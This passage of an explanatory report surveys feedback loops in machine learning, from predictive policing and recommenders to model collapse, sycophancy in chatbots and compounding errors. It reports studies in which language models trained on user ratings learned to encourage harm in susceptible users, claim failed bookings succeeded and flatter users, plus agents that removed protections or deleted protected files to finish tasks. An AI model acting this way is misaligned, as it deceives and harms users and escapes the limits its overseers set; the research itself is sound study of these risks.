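with b = 1. This is the one-variable forecasting loop exactly at its threshold, where nothing pulls it back and the constant term pushes it the same distance every round. If extra patrols find fewer and fewer new incidents, b falls below 1. With b = 0.5, meaning that finds grow with the square root of patrols, r settles at 1.21 and A's share at 54.8%.

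The model shows how a small difference, or no difference, can become a large one in the records, but it is not a measurement of any city. Whether a real department's feedback loop runs away depends on how the number of incidents it finds grows with its patrols, how fast it discards old records and how much of its data comes from residents. The urn model does not supply these values, so they have to be measured.

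### Recommenders that stop showing most items

A recommender gets data only on people's reactions to the items it shows them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a system that shows a user five items at a time. The more interested the user was in an item, the more likely they were to click on it. Clicking or not clicking then slightly changed their interest, by an amount that varied from item to item. The researchers compared five ways of choosing which items to show over 5,000 steps.

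All of the five methods except the one that chose at random quickly narrowed to the handful of items whose appeal grew most with clicks. Two of the four that narrowed were bandit algorithms, which deliberately try items they have little data on. They narrowed more slowly than a recommender that always had exact information about the user's current interests, so in this setting better predictions made the narrowing faster. A designer who compared these three only on the accuracy of their predictions would have preferred the one that narrowed fastest. The remaining method narrowed faster still, because it ranked items by how strongly clicks reinforced their appeal.

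Trying random items usually slows the narrowing, but it can also speed it up by uncovering the items that reinforce themselves most strongly. Jiang and colleagues recommend adding new items continually, so that the pool grows at least in proportion to the time elapsed. If it grows more slowly, the system must show some items again and again without end. Real video sites add items all the time, so simulations with a fixed catalogue probably overstate the narrowing on such sites.

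Chance can determine which items become popular. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* describes simulations in which a recommender retrains on choices it has influenced. The same item could be popular in one run and obscure in another, even though the simulated people had the same tastes. A different training method made the recommendations more accurate and more stable.

The evidence from deployed services is much more mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the films recommended and the films watched by users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, both became less diverse over time. In a 2015 study of Facebook, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that users' own choices limited what they saw more than the algorithm did. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) linked online services to both greater political polarisation and greater exposure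 to opposing views. Three other studies of online news, from 2016 to 2018, found evidence against narrowing.

Some of this conflict is to be expected, because a service's logs record only what people clicked among the items it showed them. A drop in variety could come from the recommender, from people settling into their tastes, or from both. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to give some users recommendations that don't depend on their past clicks and compare them with other users over months. The simulations show that a recommender can narrow its own data, but these field studies don't establish how often deployed recommenders do so, or by how much.

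### Why the measured error can fall

Engineers normally check a model on held-out data, which are records they kept back from training. In a closed loop, this check can overstate the model's accuracy, because the held-out records come from the same loop as the training records. Suppose a website values a house at £300,000 when it would otherwise have sold for £330,000. If buyer and seller both trust the estimate, the house sells for £300,000 and the estimate appears in the records as perfectly accurate.

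*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulated a website that estimates house prices, using the Boston housing dataset. With probability p, each simulated user paid a price drawn at random from a range around the site's estimate; otherwise, the user paid the price in the dataset. New sales replaced the oldest ones, and the site retrained its model at regular intervals. When most users followed the estimates closely, the model's R² on held-out data (the share of the variation in prices that it explains) rose towards 1, the highest possible value, even though nothing in the simulation had made the model better at predicting what a house would have sold for without its influence.

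A little algebra shows where the improvement comes from. Let e be the measured squared error and e₀ its value before the loop closes. Khritankov sets the spread of the followers' prices to s times the current error, so a small s means that they keep close to the estimate. If retraining leaves the estimates themselves much as they were, the next measured error is

e(t+1) = (1 − p)·e₀ + p·s·e(t).

This is the forecasting loop again, with feedback strength ps. For p = 0.7 and s = 0.3, the error settles at 0.3/0.79, or 38% of its original value. The site appears to have removed more than half of its error, but the apparent gain comes entirely from users copying the estimates.

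The error can also grow. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives conditions under which the errors shrink to zero and conditions under which they spread without limit. In tests on synthetic data, the errors shrank towards zero when everyone copied the prediction exactly (p = 1, s = 0), spread more and more widely when everyone used it loosely (p = 1, s = 3), and hardly changed when one user in ten followed it (p = 0.1, s = 0.9). The formula above gives the same three outcomes. A growing error is less dangerous than a shrinking one, because an engineer would notice it.

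This loop could arise in house prices, because websites display estimates to the people who set the prices. In another theoretical study, *The Economics of Machine Learning Feedback Loops*, Malik and Manzoor model a housing market in which displayed estimates pull sale prices towards them and the algorithm comes to overstate its accuracy.

A model can also learn to predict people's behaviour accurately while misjudging their interests. Baumann describes a simulated recommender whose decisions raised or lowered the chance of a click by 20%. The retrained model learned to predict clicks, as intended, but the clicks no longer matched people's interests. After about 10,000 steps, its predictions differed from those interests by about 0.2, too high for one group of users and too low for the other. From a user's point of view, the system kept recommending things because they had clicked on similar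 things before, whether or not they cared about them.

In teaching, a model that accurately predicts a student's results can still keep the student from showing what they can do. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) analyses an automated tutor that adjusts the difficulty of its tasks. If the tutor underestimates a student, it sets easy remedial work. The student succeeds, as the tutor predicted, which reinforces the low estimate. The paper argues that the tutor has to guarantee that the student regularly gets work just beyond what they can already do alone, and that neither reducing the tutor's average error nor setting occasional random tasks will solve the problem.

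Khritankov suggests retraining a simple baseline model on the same data and watching its accuracy, which should not improve over time. If it does, users may be following the predictions. This is a useful warning but proves little, since prices may also become easier to predict for outside reasons. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes a method meant to distinguish drift caused by a model from other drift, and reports good results on synthetic and partly synthetic data. A more direct check, where practical, is to keep some cases out of the loop, for example by hiding the estimate for a random sample of houses, and measure the error on those.

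### Refitting a model to its own samples

When a generative model is trained on its own output, each new version learns only from what the last one happened to produce. A simple example is a Gaussian, the bell curve, which is defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The first step draws 100 samples from a Gaussian with variance 1 and fits a new Gaussian, using the samples' mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Each later step draws 100 samples from the newest Gaussian and fits another in the same way.

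The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 100 samples, the expected loss is 1% per generation, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37% of the original. The median is only about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average.

The mean also drifts, because sampling errors carry over from each generation to the next. After 100 generations, it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started. A single run therefore produces a narrow curve centred in the wrong place. A test on the latest data would not reveal the problem, because each new model fits its training data about as well as the first model did.

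Rare items can disappear altogether. If a word makes up 1% of a text and the next model learns from 100 words sampled from it, there is a 37% chance that the sample does not contain the word. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives the word probability zero, so it cannot come back in any later generation. A larger sample only delays the loss, because every rare word is eventually missing from some generation's sample.

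As Hardt recounts, Shumailov and colleagues, along with other researchers, drew attention to this kind of degeneration in language models in 2024. Models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose parts of the original distribution, a concern that became known as model collapse. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the result depends on discarding the old data. If each new batch of generated data is added to the real data and all the earlier batches, the damage stays bounded.

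The Gaussian example shows why. The expected loss of variance in one generation equals the average squared shift of the mean. If the new batch is one of k equal batches in the pool, it shifts the pool's mean by only 1/k as much, so the expected loss falls from 1% to 1%/k². As the pool grows, the losses are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on, which total about 1.6%. The expected variance therefore never falls below about 98.4% of the original, even though real data make up a vanishing share of the pool.

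Keeping old data therefore helps more here than it did for the patrols. In the urn model, it only slows the drift towards 100%, because every round pushes towards district A however large the record is. The Gaussian has no such push, and its losses come from sampling error, which shrinks as the pool grows.

Adding fresh real data also works, even if each generation discards all older data. If each generation trains on 90 samples from the previous model and 10 new samples from the original Gaussian, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original.

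### Mixtures of real and generated text

Hardt's 2026 paper on retraining, whose stable-signal theorem concerned predictions that influence their own outcomes, also has a version for language models. The role of the stable signal falls to real text. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of one) in each context. Let P\* stand for these probabilities in real text, and P(t) for those of the model after t rounds. If a share λ of the training text comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real text, then

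P(t+1) − P\* = λ·(P(t) − P\*).

With 10% real text, λ is 0.9, so each round removes a tenth of the remaining error and seven rounds remove more than half. Hardt proves that the error still goes to zero if the real share shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original, which goes to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of the original, even though every round includes some real text.

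Hardt also covers the case in which the developer keeps all the data, where the error shrinks much more slowly. If each round adds 10% real and 90% generated text to the pool, the error falls roughly as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Keeping old data protects against the sampling losses in the Gaussian example, but it also preserves the earlier models' mistakes. A developer who starts with good data therefore has reason to keep everything, though early generated text that turns out to be bad is worth deleting.

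Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round, which removes sampling error. Under that assumption, a model trained only on its own output (λ = 1) stays exactly as it was. The shrinking Gaussian, by contrast, starts from the correct distribution and goes wrong only because its samples are finite. Hardt's theorem therefore shows that real text can correct an existing error, but not how much variety a model loses to finite samples. Estimating that loss requires experiments or calculations like the one behind the 95% figure above.

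How far this applies to commercial language models depends on how their developers handle data. Hardt writes that practical pipelines rarely discard data and instead add new real and generated text to it. If that is right, the scenario in which each model learns only from the last one is a poor guide to what will happen. But the paper is mathematical and does not measure what share of any developer's training text is generated, or whether variety has fallen from one commercial model to the next. Developers may not know the share themselves, since text collected from the web isn't always labelled with its source.

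The share of real text can also differ between subjects. In Hardt's equations each context evolves separately, and the theorem assumes the same proportion of real text in every context. Suppose real text makes up 10% of the data overall, but nobody is writing anything new in some small language, so all new text in it comes from models. Then λ is 1 for contexts in that language, and the model's errors there remain while the average error over all languages keeps falling.

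## Systems that change the people who score them

Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it never favours a model for how it would change its users. Some other ways of choosing a model do, such as letting several models each influence their own users for a while and keeping the one with the best score. A model can then be chosen because it made its users easier to predict or please, although nobody asked for that.

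### An incentive that short-sighted training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news recommender whose developer judges it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better, or by changing its users' interests or driving some users away until the remaining clicks are easier to predict. An incentive to influence users in this way exists whenever doing so would raise the score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learning algorithm would not follow it however long it trained, and revealed if it would. A developer may unknowingly rely on the incentive staying hidden, then reveal it with a change to the training method that seems harmless.

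They built two very small environments to test for this. In one, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more at the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −½ per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation here stands for influencing one's own future inputs, so a learner that is supposed to consider only the current reward passes the test if it defects.

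The other environment is a prediction task in which the learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than ½ for the first, the second stops being random at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, the total squared error averages 2 per step when the learner predicts zero for both, and about 1.25 when it predicts just over ½ for the first. A learner fails this test if it makes the worse prediction in order to make the next one easier.

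Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was as short-sighted as before, and selection depended only on its result on the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, and more frequent selection made failure more common.

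It may seem odd that a score from a single step can favour long-term behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates with probability p has an expected reward of

p − p/2 − ½.

The first term comes from the learner's previous move and the second from its current one. Ordinary training holds the previous move fixed, so only the second term counts, and p falls. Selection compares whole learners, each in the conditions it has created, so both terms count and the total rises with p. Retraining differs from minimising performative risk in the same way.

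Even without an outer loop, a learner set to ignore future rewards can still act as if it valued them. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and set it to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because the learner tended to repeat its moves, its estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation (reward 0), and its estimate for defecting from steps that followed defection (reward −½). Cooperating therefore had the higher estimate.

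The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the next one to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the cooperator. Swapping cut failures to nearly the rate seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

The remedy did not work well in a third experiment, which simulated a news site. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and how often users returned depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way had caused more change than equally accurate ones trained the ordinary way. The simulation guarantees some change, so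 the experiment is evidence only about how the training method affects the speed and size of that change.

Companies run a similar outer loop when they test versions of a product on separate groups of users and keep the one that scores best. If the trial lasts long enough, a version can win by changing its users. The equivalent of context swapping would be to move users between versions during the trial, so that no version keeps the users it has influenced.

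### Which version of the user to satisfy

A system scored on how satisfied its users are can still raise its score by changing what they want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A recommender that plans for long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move its users towards the preferences that are easier to satisfy.

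In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one trained for short-term engagement did the same to a lesser degree. They took the preferences that users would develop under random recommendations as a baseline, and trained a third recommender with a penalty for departing from it. By their measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than the one with the penalty. They could also forecast the shifts from past interaction data almost as well as if they had known the true rules governing the simulated users' behaviour. The baseline is deliberately cautious, so the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. They wrote at the time that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind real recommenders have.

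A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), explains why "satisfy the user" is an ambiguous goal. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and its mathematics usually assumes that a single fixed function gives the reward for each action. In the paper's model, the reward also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

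In their main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, constant exposure adds up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best for both the present Bob and the believer, so someone has to decide whose ratings count.

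| Whose ratings count | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | converts him, if it plans three or more steps ahead | early objections are outvoted later |
| Bob's at the end | converts him, even if it plans only one step | early objections count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keeps him one | he can't change his mind |
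| Bob's at the current step only | leaves him alone | in other cases, it ignores delayed harm |
| those of every possible Bob, none of whom may end up worse off than with no system | does nothing | it rules out most useful help |

Counting only a person's original ratings doesn't remove the incentive to change him either. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates, and keeps him there.

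Changing the planning horizon does not solve the problem in general. Bob is safe from a system that plans only one or two steps ahead, but such a system may choose clickbait, which gets a click but later loses the reader's trust. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They compare eight objectives and conclude that each one either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical.

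They also argue that the mathematics alone may not show which objective is right. Suppose the system recommends exercise, which Bob hates on the first day and enjoys from then on. The numbers could be the same, but most people would call this good coaching.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements, is closest to the second row of the table because people judge a response after it has affected them. Flattery, a confident tone or an omission can therefore earn a reward if it leads them to rate the response more highly.

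### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the ratings come from users who reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, the current version talked to users simulated by a second language model, which also supplied ratings such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the next version with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples.

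There were four settings, with 128,000 opening prompts in total. In the first, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and they liked being encouraged. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

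The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful under the same training.

Most people seeking therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging addiction, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. Background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage addiction among the susceptible 2% and to give the others appropriate advice. It also learned to target the 2% when the text did not say they were gullible.

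A simple calculation shows why a group as small as 2% of users is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 1. A model that treats everyone alike would lose 0.96 points on average by encouraging harm. A model that can tell the groups apart would gain 0.02 points on average by encouraging only the susceptible users. The size of the group affects how quickly training finds this strategy, but the strategy raises the average rating however small the group is.

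Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired with the bookings. The chatbot stopped lying about them and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for a trip.

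Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often found no change after the harmful training, and they found none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. The prompts in these tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which participants in the US, the UK and India discuss public policy, finance or health with a model. The test measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change. However, a test like this could detect a behaviour aimed at 2% of users only if it included enough of those users.

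Williams and colleagues' experiments involved no real users, so the results show how training responds to a given pattern of ratings, but not how common that pattern is. The model mostly learned which users would reward which response, without having to change them. In the third setting, however, its advice changed what users did, and their actions then changed their ratings. That setting assumes that the harmful action turns out to be a good experience, an assumption Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

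### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has since run a related experiment on its own chatbot's users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to chatbots that differed only in the weight given to the predicted-heart reward.

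| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to someone who had typed gibberish. Both chatbots with a weight on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

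The other visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. A warmer tone may have further effects. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes an experiment in which original and warm-trained models answered the same questions, with and without a user's mistaken belief attached. This separates errors caused by agreeing with the user from errors the model would have made anyway.

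Han and colleagues assigned users at random, so their trial is good causal evidence that training a chatbot on real reactions changes the chatbot and the reactions it gets. The trial measured one cycle of this feedback. We can't tell from hearts and average scores whether the chatbot learned to treat susceptible users differently or changed anyone's beliefs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

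OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The first explanation mentions thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so it is unclear how much they had influenced earlier versions.

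Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The small share of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI let this outweigh the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

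The user trial was a poor check on this problem. OpenAI says such trials look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had already rewarded the update for thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI then judged it partly by the same kind of rating in the trial. If people rate agreeable answers highly, both steps favour them. This is the outer loop from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with a company's launch decision as the selection step.

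The episode involved a deployed model, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Han and colleagues' trial, which varied the weight on one reward and little else, is stronger evidence that user reactions can shift a model in this way.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let concerns about behaviour block a release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The added weight on long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that users soon tire of. But as Bob's case shows, it could also reward a system for changing users so that they are satisfied with it.

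### Biases that people and models pass back and forth

People's reactions change a model through training, and the model also changes people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports that, in experiments with 1,401 participants, interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased, often without their noticing. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between people, both because AI systems tend to amplify the biases they learn and because people respond differently to an AI system than to another person. The Debrief, a news site, reported that participants were less influenced when the researchers told them that the AI system's decisions came from a person, and that accurate AI systems improved people's judgements.

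The one-variable loop from the start of the report can describe both results. Suppose that people have a bias x, that a model trained on their judgements has a bias kx, and that people who use it move a fraction m of the way towards the model. Their new bias is

x(t+1) = (1 + m(k − 1))·x(t).

If the model exaggerates people's bias by half (k = 1.5) and people move a tenth of the way towards the model's judgements, their bias grows by 5% per round and doubles in about 14 rounds. If the model has no bias (k = 0), people's bias shrinks by 10% per round. The bias grows whenever k is above 1, even if people move only slightly towards the model. But this feedback continues only if developers train later models on the changed judgements. A laboratory experiment can show that models exaggerate people's bias and that people move towards a model's judgements, without showing how often this happens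 outside the laboratory.

### Agreeable chatbots and false certainty

A person and a chatbot can also form a feedback loop during a conversation, even though the chatbot's weights stay fixed. Its replies affect what the person believes and writes next, and that text affects its later replies. Since 2025, journalists have reported on people who became convinced of strange ideas in this way. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and journalists have linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

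These case reports show that such episodes happen, but without a comparison group they can't show how often chatbots cause them or how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots told users in 37.5% of their messages that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. A review, *Characterizing the spiral*, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue for longer after chatbots made such claims or endorsed a delusion. This is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in an idea may both talk for longer and draw more agreement from chatbots.

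*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the loop. A user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of them as her opinion, choosing each with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. She assumes the chatbot picked that piece at random and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the correct way to learn from evidence.

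Each report multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, she needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. If the chatbot really picks at random, the chance that this ever happens is at most (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. A chatbot that always backs her latest opinion, and invents evidence when necessary, convinces her of the false claim in half of the simulated conversations.

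Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that never lies but reports whichever true piece of evidence supports her opinion, if there is one. When she states the false claim, the chance that at least one of the two pieces supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When she states the true claim, 16% of reports are misleading, because both pieces then have to point the wrong way. If she believes the false claim with probability q, the overall chance of a misleading report is

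0.16 + 0.48q.

At q = 0.5 this is 40%, the same as for a chatbot that picks at random. It passes 50% when q reaches about 0.71, and above that value misleading reports outnumber accurate ones on average. An undecided user crosses that value after receiving three more misleading reports than accurate ones. In the simulations, this chatbot caused fewer false convictions than the lying one but more than one that picked at random.

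A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said, caused fewer false convictions than one that lied to agree with the user, at every level of lying. This comparison isolates the effect of feedback. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, because they could learn to discount its replies. But moderate sycophancy still raised their rate of false conviction above the baseline, and a chatbot that selected true evidence was more dangerous to them than one that lied, probably because selection is harder to detect.

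The simulations establish what causes what inside the model. Chandra and colleagues suggest that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist, but their reasoner has no source of evidence except the chatbot. A real person can ask a friend or look something up, which would weaken the loop. This may be why withdrawal from other people matters in *Technological folie à deux*, where Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots' agreeableness and people's own biases can strengthen false beliefs and increase social isolation. Their simulated conversations began with a worker wondering whether coworkers had deliberately left him out of lunch, and became more paranoid. A language model played the worker, so these conversations aren't evidence about human patients.

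*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, describes a 2026 experimental study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues that found an effect on people milder than delusion. Sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with someone else, but increased their trust in the AI system and their preference for it. If developers train on those preferences, the next version will be more sycophantic.

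## Feedback within a single run, without retraining

A feedback loop like the one between a chatbot and its user can also form without a person. If an agent changes a web page and later loads it, its earlier output becomes part of its input. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that language models can adapt their outputs in this way while their parameters stay the same. Such loops end with the run unless something from it persists into the next one.

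### How one mistake leads to others

The oldest theory of such loops concerns imitation. Suppose engineers train a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, to drive by copying a human driver. In situations the driver met, the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε. But the driver stayed on the road, so the training examples don't show what to do on the verge. Once the policy steers onto the verge, it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the trip.

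In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved that over T steps, using the copy adds at most on the order of εT² to the total penalty. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the added penalty also cannot exceed T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to the copy's inability to recover from a mistake. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and on average it affects about half of them.

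With ε = 0.001, the expected number of steps spent off the road is as follows.

| Length of trip | Someone puts the car back after each mistake | The copy has a 1 in 5 chance of getting back at each step | The copy never gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.0 | 5.0 | 368 |

Testing the copy open-loop on the driver's own trips would give the total error expected if someone always put the car back on course. If the copy never gets back on course, doubling the trip from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the total error. If it has even a modest chance of getting back, feedback corrects the errors, and the total grows only in proportion to the length of the trip.

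*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) reports that plain copying cannot, in general, do better than an error that grows with the square of the run's length. Most remedies teach the copy to recover from its mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists several, such as adding noise while collecting the examples, so that the expert has to demonstrate corrections. Another is DAgger, in which the copy acts and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the copy reaches. Many experiments have found methods like DAgger better than plain copying, although *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case they are not. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also cites a result in which a different training loss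 entirely removes the extra error from longer runs.

Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that they can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the controlled system is stable. For example, a deviation that grows by 5% per step is 131 times as large after 100 steps. This growth comes from the loop between a stable system and a slightly imperfect copy of the expert, so it is emergent in the sense used here. Training examples that cover enough situations prevent exponential growth, even when the system is unstable.

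### Errors that a language model reads back

Language models learn to continue a text in a way that is consistent with what came before, so a context full of mistakes might make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a very easy task. The model received a dictionary that paired many common words with numbers. At each turn it got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running sum.

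If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of finishing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. In the experiment, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Their accuracy fell as the run went on, so within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

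To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history the model saw. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models suffered from it too, but models that write out their reasoning before answering did not. In a separate test of how many steps a model can carry out in one turn, GPT-5 with such reasoning completed over 2,100.

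If a model's error rate at each step is 2% plus k times the share of earlier steps it got wrong, the rate drifts towards 2%/(1 − k), which is 4% for k = 0.5 and 20% for k = 0.9. Reasoning before answering would correspond to a k of about zero. The linear relationship is an assumption, but it shows how a model could look reliable on single steps and do badly over a long run.

The result also depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only had to go up by 1 each turn stayed correct under conditions where the running sum had failed.

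In the running-sum task, the model received no feedback that it had gone wrong. Such feedback can improve a model's output. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), a model revised its answers after checks on their structure and content. Quality rose at first and levelled off after about three rounds.

### Chasing a score during a run

A check of this kind helps only if it measures the right thing. When it doesn't, the result can be what Pan and colleagues (2024) named in-context reward hacking. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) define an agent as having hacked its reward if the run's helpfulness rating has risen since the first action while its safety rating has fallen. They describe two ways this can happen.

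In output refinement, the model revises a text based on how earlier versions performed. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 revise Twitter posts to increase engagement, and the posts also became more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes its plan when it meets an obstacle. For example, an agent told to delete a list of items may find that one is protected and try to remove the protection. Pan and colleagues saw a GPT-3.5 agent try to delete protected files to complete more of its task.

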